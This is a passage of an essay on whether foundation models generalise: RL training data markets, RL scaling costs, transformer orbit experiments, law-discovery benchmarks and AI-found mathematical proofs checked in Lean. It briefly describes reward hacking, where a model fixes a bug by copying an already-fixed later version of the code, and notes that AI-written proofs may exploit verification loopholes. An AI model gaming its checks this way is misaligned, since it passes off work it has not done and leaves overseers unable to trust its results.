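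A one-bit score can also improve more than one behavior. When the algorithm reinforces a successful attempt of 10,000 tokens, it can strengthen dozens of useful habits at once, such as checking a result or trying a simpler case first. This is possible because the model already had those habits to some degree, or the attempt wouldn't have contained them.

### Experts, rubrics and imitation offices

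People have to write the tasks and usually the method for scoring them. If a program cannot check the work, experts write a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover, and a second language model grades each attempt against it. Experts also write example answers for the earlier stages of training. The model practises in an environment, which may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a booking website or a financial data terminal. In a spreadsheet environment, the task might be to summarise revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

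Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack may cost $300,000. One company estimates that developers then spend around $2,400 on computing power for each task. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If spent entirely on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them.

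High-quality training environments are harder to buy, partly because models find ways to score well without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which somebody has already fixed it. Interviewees said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision, and that managing the experts is harder than finding them.

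*Feeding the machine*, a feature article from late 2025, gives a rough industry estimate of more than $10 billion a year spent on training data, nearly all of it by about five companies. Mercor, one of the suppliers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays The Information's account of a financial document. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that the company raised money in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

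Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network. If they shared two thirds of $2 billion equally, each would earn about $270 a year, so most may do little or no work. Those who do work can earn a lot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models.

Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, expects the demand to grow. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, he counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated the models. He argues that a model needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it. Foody sells this knowledge, so he benefits if models need it, but his customers presumably pay because they agree that models do. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the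 US economy*, only 208 of 923 occupations have any task with at least five prompts in the public benchmarks it covers. Among healthcare practitioners, the figure is 12 of 89. Companies may well train models on occupations that no public test covers, so the map probably understates their progress.

### One course or hundreds of experts

Patel cites this industry as part of his case that models stay inefficient after pretraining. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he describes advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic reviews of company mergers. He estimates that teaching a model each such skill takes hundreds of experts or more, while an educated person might need a single course. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas under GRPO a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

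The comparison is not entirely fair, because the person and the model are trained for different purposes. A course in Word teaches one person to format the documents that come up in one job, while a developer wants a model that handles almost any document for millions of customers and may hire hundreds of experts to cover the variations. Patel's single course also leaves out the years a newly trained lawyer spends learning from colleagues. Buying data from hundreds of experts doesn't prove that a model needs that many. Testing the claim would require training the same model with the work of 1, 10 and 100 experts and comparing the results with those of people who had taken the course. I know of no published experiment that does this.

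One small experiment suggests that the amount of training data RL needs can be modest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) applied RL to Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Just 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement on tasks with checkable answers. A student could work through 1,000 exercises in a year or two, although the model attempts each one many times. The model's pretraining had also covered a lot of mathematics, and pretraining may not cover merger reviews as thoroughly.

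Patel also argued that developers can copy data more easily than training tricks, citing how quickly open models catch up. The bit count suggests why copying would work particularly well for skills learned by RL. The leading developer runs thousands of failed attempts to find a few good ones. A rival can collect good attempts from the leader's public model and train on every token in them, without repeating the search. But copying may not supply everything. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, who make many of the leading open models. These developers would have little reason to buy from Mercor if they could get everything they needed from their rivals' answers.

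### Whether a trained skill carries over

If practice at one skill improved many others, developers would not need a separate supply of tasks for every occupation. Public evidence on whether skills transfer this way is limited. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research trains a model in a single field, typically code or mathematics, and reports the gains in that field.

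Some results are encouraging. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and found that RL also improved its performance in other fields, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often worsened it. *Where and What to Reward?* compared RL on mathematics with RL on open-ended conversation, where a second network scored the replies. Neither the choice of prompts nor the type of reward was decisive for performance on tasks with checkable answers. Conversation is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics, so both kinds of training probably helped it use what it had learned in pretraining.

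However, skills carry over unevenly. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on one field at a time and found that the effect on other fields varied markedly with the training field. Using these differences to decide what to train on next gave better results in all six fields than choosing at random. One founder of a company that makes reinforcement learning environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but help less with other skills.

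How much a model gains from RL seems to depend largely on its pretraining. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports that models improve very little in fields that are rare in pretraining data, such as abstract logic, when they practice in other fields. It concludes that RL mainly brings out and refines knowledge the model already has. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) had found something similar by giving models many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models beat the pretrained models they came from when each had a single attempt, but the pretrained models solved more problems when each had hundreds. This suggests that RL had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. But when Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, it solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however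 many attempts it was given.

These findings fit Sutskever's comparison of the models to a student who has practised one kind of problem for 10,000 hours, but they do not show that RL generalises worse than pretraining. According to the reply to Ord and Patel, neither generalises very far, and pretraining only appears to generalise far because its data cover so many subjects. If so, developers could get broad ability from RL by making the practice equally broad, which is roughly what they are paying Mercor to help them do.

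### What further scaling costs

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The first shows that the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing power to think about each answer. The second shows that using 100 times as much computing power for RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. Later data from o3 showed a similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

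Each GPT generation typically used 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that this increase gives about the same gain as using 1,000 times as much thinking. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, so matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times as much RL compute.

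Companies could afford the first large increases in RL because they had started with so little. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget, the total cost of training rises by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4, judging by its launch chart in July 2025. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would require replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 graphics processors with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. He thought one more tenfold increase might be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

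The arithmetic is sound, but it extends a trend from a few tests and assumes that the method and the starting model stay the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that RL performance follows an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the score before RL, C is the computing power spent, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, spending ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 points. That fits Ord's view that returns fall. But the study also found that different training recipes have different ceilings, so a better recipe can achieve what more spending on the old one could not.

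Ord suggested that companies might have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence, but the progress of 2026 counts against that. He had assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster early in the year. A better pretrained model also passes more tasks at the start of RL, so it learns more from the same number of attempts. Ord expected most further gains from RL to require many more reasoning tokens for each answer. On ARC-AGI-3, at least, GPT-6 Astra did not need them. With its memory features on, it came close to full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. Companies have not published how much RL went into these models, so outsiders cannot check whether Ord's million-to-one exchange rate still holds.

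## Finding the law behind the observations

A model that needs a vast amount of practice might still learn the few rules behind what it practised. People who think foundation models generalise poorly from first principles suspect that the models often predict well without learning those rules. Planetary orbits make a good test, because astronomers could predict them accurately before anyone knew the law that governs them.

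In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can work out where it will go next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two masses,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, a falling stone and the tides. An ellipse fitted to the orbit of Mars is no help with any of these.

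### Two laws for one orbit

A learner can predict accurately without having found the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's inverse-square force with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both give an object at distance 1 an inward acceleration of 1. If the object starts there with a sideways speed of 1, both laws keep it on the same circle forever, because circular motion requires an acceleration of v²/r, which is also 1. No recording of that orbit, however long or precise, can show which law produced it.

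Releasing an object at rest from distance 2 can distinguish the two laws. The object accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the spring-like one, so after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. If the instrument's typical error is 0.1, we would pick the wrong law about a quarter of the time from one release, but less than 2% of the time from the average of ten.

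Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, a learner can recover the law if and only if each pair of candidate laws can be distinguished by some permitted experiment. This applies to people as well as networks. A network that learns from recordings may fail because the recordings fit more than one law, in which case a larger network would fail too. Varied recordings can sometimes take the place of experiments. For example, a spring-like force produces elliptical orbits, as gravity does, but its centre of attraction is at the middle of the ellipse rather than at a focus, so recordings of a few elongated orbits would rule it out.

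### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on varied data. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months, which produced 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to predict the next bin. In systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

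The team then tested what the network carried over to a new task. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so a learner's predictions on new cases show which rules it favours. A network that had found Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn to calculate forces.

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and ran a program that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was

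F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂),

and another was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The examples and the search program were not to blame. When the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple learner, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on records of games nearly always chose a legal move. When the team fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. To predict legal moves, a network only needs to know which moves the board allows, and predicting a planet's next position may likewise not require knowing the force on it.

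Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet and a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. The models only needed to fit a single constant to 1/r², yet most of their predictions were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law, so they had failed to recognise that it applied here.

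### Kepler or Newton inside the network

Two papers from February 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows about transformers. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three choices in the training set-up.

The first was the division into bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated and has to learn which ones are close together. The original network learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four separate clouds of points. A network that does not represent distance accurately cannot calculate a force that depends on it.

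Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had found to work less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that build up when the network takes its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and continuous coordinates then worked better than bins.

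The last change was to how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so the current position and the one before it are enough. When the network could see only two positions, a linear readout of its activations (a weighted sum of them) recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could see 100, the readout recovered the force less well, at about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With a long history, the network had become a Kepler, and with a short one a Newton.

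The Keplerian network also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction therefore doesn't favour Newton here. The force was especially hard to detect in the original set-up. In one week, the sun's gravity moves Earth about 0.014 astronomical units from where a straight line through its last two positions would put it, which is the width of a single bin. For a planet 30 times as far from the sun, the shift is 900 times smaller.

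Liu and colleagues supplied the crucial insight. They limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also gave every orbit the same central mass, which makes the force easier to represent. Their result is good evidence that transformers can represent forces, but weaker evidence that a transformer would discover the law without a physicist to set up the training.

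Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning itself destroyed the physics the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment, left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear readout to one of its deeper layers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readout's estimates of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The stars' masses varied in the original training data but were all the same in the fine-tuning data. Internò and colleagues found that training on this narrower set had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

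A formula search on the readout produced a 1/r² term plus a leftover term involving distance and mass, so the network had only approximated Newton's law. The average error was still about 25%. Much of the original criticism also still applies, because Vafa and colleagues had tested how the network adapts to a new task, and it did badly. A student who understood gravity would not forget about distance after exercises in which all the stars had the same mass.

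All of these networks are tiny by current standards and were trained only on orbits. The experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning a usable law, but they don't show that a frontier model, which has been trained on physics textbooks and can write code, has the same weakness.

### Recombining known parts

A learner that has found the rules should be able to combine familiar parts in new ways, which researchers call compositional generalisation. Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing inherent in neural networks makes them generalise this way. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supported this argument in 2018 with an experiment in which they trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that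 had seen "jump" only on its own during training correctly handled at most about 1% of new commands containing it.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary network can learn to combine familiar words in new ways, provided its training repeatedly requires it to. They asked people to learn an invented language from a few examples. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted about 81% of new combinations correctly. A transformer with only 1.4 million parameters did about as well after training on many small languages that each gave the words different meanings. The same method failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in training, which suggests that the network had learned a more limited skill than a person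 who understands "twice".

More recent work suggests that ordinary models can learn this skill. Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that standard networks start to recombine parts correctly as data and model size grow, if the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of them. The model could then handle longer chains than it had practised. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, though the researchers still had to design practice that required combining operations.

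Tools have removed some of the classic failures of frontier models. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. A current model can write a short program that applies the rule for multiplication exactly to numbers of any length. This is a reasonable way for a machine to use a rule, just as it is reasonable for people to multiply on paper.

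Programs help less when the rule is hard to write down. Lappin reviews tests of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, for example whether a description of men at a football match implies that some men are playing a sport. Language models do about as well as people on sentences from the collection they trained on, but their scores drop quickly on sentences from elsewhere. Lappin concludes that they rely more on powerful pattern recognition than on deeper reasoning.

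### Altered laws of physics

A frontier model can recite Newton's law of gravity, so asking it to rediscover the law proves little. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses altered laws. For instance, gravity might be proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The model chooses experiments in a simulator, sees the results and submits an equation. There are 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area combines three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three kinds of system. In the more complicated systems, the altered law is one of several equations that determine the result. An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, even if its constants are wrong.

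GPT-5, the best model in the original *NewtonBench* results, found the right form of the law in 75.9% of tasks overall and 40.3% in complex systems. Surprisingly, access to code made the stronger models worse. GPT-5's scores show far more than recall, but changing an exponent leaves most of the familiar law in place, and the model is given the relevant quantities from the start.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, including invisible particles, an extra dimension, and forces that periodically switch between attraction and repulsion. The model places test particles, observes their noisy paths, and revises its theory over several rounds. To pass a world, it must both predict new paths to within about 10% and explain the physics well enough to satisfy a marking scheme written by experts. The strongest of 11 models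 passed about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. It also gained less from extra experiments, which Wiemann and colleagues interpret as a tendency to fit the data without rethinking the theory.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent detailed scores. They tested 14 models in two ways on each of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one test, the model looks for a formula that fits real data better than the published ones. In the other, it runs experiments in a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with new structure added, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance.

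| Model | Structure of the altered law (50 = the published formula) | Fit to real data (50 = the best published formula) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3 | 50.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 44.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.7 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5 | 20.6 |

In the first column, most models averaged little more than 50, the score a model would get by always finding the published formula but missing every addition. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law on 42% of problems.

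To separate memory from discovery, Huang and colleagues first asked the models to write down each published formula without seeing any data. The models later recovered the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time for the 11 formulas that every model knew, compared with 61% for the 46 that no model knew. In both groups, they recovered the complete law, including the new part, only 12 to 13% of the time. On the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published formula but none found the new part.

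As with the circular orbit, a formula that fitted the data well wasn't necessarily valid. When one model's formula fitted the real data better than another's, it was also the more scientifically valid of the two only 54% of the time, barely above chance. One formula fitted nuclear data best by introducing a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

GPT-6's score is nonetheless 14 points above GPT-5.5's, and it recovered the full law on 39% of the problems whose published formulas no model could recall, which is hard to explain as memory. Huang and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and allowed 30 turns, so more effort might well raise the scores, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the symbol games of DiG-bench. They had people check the tasks and the automatic graders but did not have anyone attempt the problems. A typical physicist might also miss an unexpected term in noisy data,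 so we can't tell from this benchmark whether the models are worse than people.

Astra's near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frontier model can find rules reliably when the world is small and free of noise. Laws of nature are harder to find because the data are noisy and several formulas may fit almost equally well. It can also be hard to notice that there is anything to explain. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a model explores simulated rooms in which at most one law of ordinary physics has changed. The room with unchanged physics contains three balls and a grey tile that does nothing, so the model must also avoid inventing a law where none is needed.

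### Models that stop at a given year

Altered laws are artificial, and a real discovery may require a new concept as well as a new equation. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have read the answer, and success would clearly be a great achievement.

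Several groups have built models with early cut-off dates. Researchers in Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on texts up to dates between 1913 and 1946, mainly so that historians and social scientists could study the attitudes of the time. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. When they showed it a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it could write some very simple programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. In this small case, the model applied the idea of an inverse operation in a field that did not exist when its training texts were written.

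Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test with a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. When given descriptions of the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity, the model sometimes suggested that light comes in definite amounts of energy, but it did not work out either theory. Hla had also chosen which experiments to describe, and recognising which results mattered was a large part of the original achievement. I know of no model with an early training cut-off that has independently made a major later discovery.

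Success would be hard to verify, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones. Failure is also hard to interpret, because these models reason poorly about most things, including physics that was well known before their cut-off. Their failure to discover relativity is therefore no evidence about what a frontier model could do. Talkie's corpus is about a thousand times what a person hears and reads by the age of 18, but only about a hundredth of a frontier corpus. Far too little text survives from before 1911 to close that gap, so nobody can run Hassabis's test fairly until models learn much more from each token.

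## Proving new results from stated axioms

Mathematics is the clearest case of reasoning from first principles, because mathematicians state a few axioms and work out what follows instead of inferring the rules from noisy observations. Between September and December 2026, foundation models settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is evidence that the models are not bad at such reasoning in general, since a general weakness should have shown in mathematics.

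### The main results

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code has 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

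Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. They often replace space-time with a grid, so someone had to prove that the results approach a sensible limit as the grid gets finer. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the theory is well defined in its pure form, without matter. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass, was still open in late November.

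OpenAI also determined how many operations two basic computations need. One is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It has taken about N log N operations for N samples since James Cooley and John Tukey published a fast method in 1965. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that needs slightly fewer, and on 24 November it proved that the minimum is N × √(log N), give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the standard model behind the result, a circuit in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available. For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, though constant factors could cancel the reduction in practice.

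The second computation is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's result of 24 November refutes that conjecture. The results for both computations include a lower bound, which is usually harder to prove than an upper bound because it has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

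On 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample built by an internal Claude model. A linear map on a finite-dimensional complex space always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only multiplies by a number. The problem was whether every bounded linear map on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, must send some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed maps with no such subspace decades earlier, but in spaces without a proper notion of angle. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and three separate proof checkers accepted the Lean version.

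### The main idea of the Riemann proof

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Leonhard Euler noticed that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) shows the factors being introduced one at a time. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s and found that its zeros control the irregularities in the primes. He conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some easily described ones, have real part 1/2.

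To see how a zero affects the primes, let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) × (y/n − 1) − y log y + 1.577y, summed over n up to y.

The last two terms cancel the steady growth of the sum. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11 and the other terms contribute −7.25, which leaves 1.86. A classical formula expresses G as a constant, 1.84, plus one wave for each zero and a negligible remainder. If a zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like y^β. When every β is 1/2, the waves together never exceed 0.046 × √y. At y = 1 million, they can shift G by at most 46, while the prime sum is about 12 million.

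A zero with β = 0.6 would produce a wave that eventually outgrows √y. Waves rise as far as they fall, so an upper bound only slightly higher than √y is enough to rule out such a zero, without a lower bound. Other waves can't mask this one forever, because a sum of waves that averages about zero and never rises far above it can't stay far below it either. Once there are no zeros to the right of 1/2, a symmetry Riemann already knew rules out those to the left.

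*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) treats these steps as well-understood transformations of a single hard estimate, the ceiling. The proof establishes the ceiling for a combination of G with similar sums, not for G itself, and only for y between Y and Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large values of Y. This is enough because all the weights in the combination are positive, so a bad zero still has a detectable effect on it.

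The idea for the ceiling came from a different version of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument in 1969. To show that an equation has few solutions, we construct, for example, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes to order 10 at every solution, meaning that the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. A nonzero polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counted with their order, so the equation has at most 10 solutions. This gives only an upper bound, which is all the Riemann argument requires.

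Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace the order of vanishing. Alpöge recognised a version of Stepanov's argument, without the higher orders, in one of OpenAI's AI-generated results. He then steered the work towards theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a prime sum that runs up to X, Claude proposed chaining about √X theta lifts, with each lift taking the place of one more order of vanishing. For primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Weil's and Stepanov's ideas, theta lifts and the proof's other number-theoretic tools already existed. The proof combines them in a new way, which includes using a chain whose length grows with X.

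### How the systems find and check proofs

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of such a search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents found that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. A vortex can then spiral inwards and stretch until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

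Staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to refute it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then gave that solution to agents working on the full problem, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to share each group's best insights with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

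The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the process, nearly 500 times as many words as Patel's 18-year-old has heard and read. Most work of this kind produces no results. When Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, all 650 ideas from its first round failed. But Anthropic reported in August that the attempt had produced a new result that nobody had asked for, about the zeros of the zeta function.

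Parallel attempts are useful when checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a search of 10,000 attempts would fail only about once in 20,000 searches. But a person or program has to identify the correct attempt, and a single wrong sign can invalidate a long proof. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

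In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. A small piece of software called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from fixed rules. Xena's post explains why this is not enough when an AI wrote the code, since models may find loopholes and Lean had a bug in 2026. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the exported proof passes the checkers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof met all four conditions within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks on all 175,187 files, which rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

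For Yang–Mills theory, the hard part was checking what the formal statement meant. OpenAI approached a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who compared the formal definitions with the usual ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's finding that the original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

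Automatic checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, because the kernel can score any number of attempts without a human grader. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on about 80 million problems that a language model had translated into Lean. It could learn nothing from problems it always failed, so for the hardest ones it generated variants, some of them easier, and trained on those. OpenAI and Anthropic have said little about how they trained the models that produced the 2026 proofs.

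### What the proofs show about generalisation

One can read all this as what data-hungry training should be good at. Mathematics has an enormous literature, exact rules and proofs that can be checked automatically. Belova and colleagues had already argued similarly that models reason deeply only where people have supplied rigorous abstractions. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the proof to the way IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching further than any human could. A proof search also spans fields, and only a system trained on the literature of all of them can search them all at once.

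Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the other four, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. This fits his account, but the sample is tiny, with only two AI proofs and three human ones, and he assigned steps to fields automatically, based on the names of files and results.

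Finding a proof is also harder than the comparison with chess suggests. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, whereas a step in a proof can introduce any function or definition. Even with only 100 sensible options at each of 50 steps, there would be 10^100 possible arguments, and 130 billion tokens would cover practically none of them. The agents must have started with an excellent sense of which steps were promising. They presumably learned much of it from data, but applying it successfully to unsolved problems is a form of generalisation.

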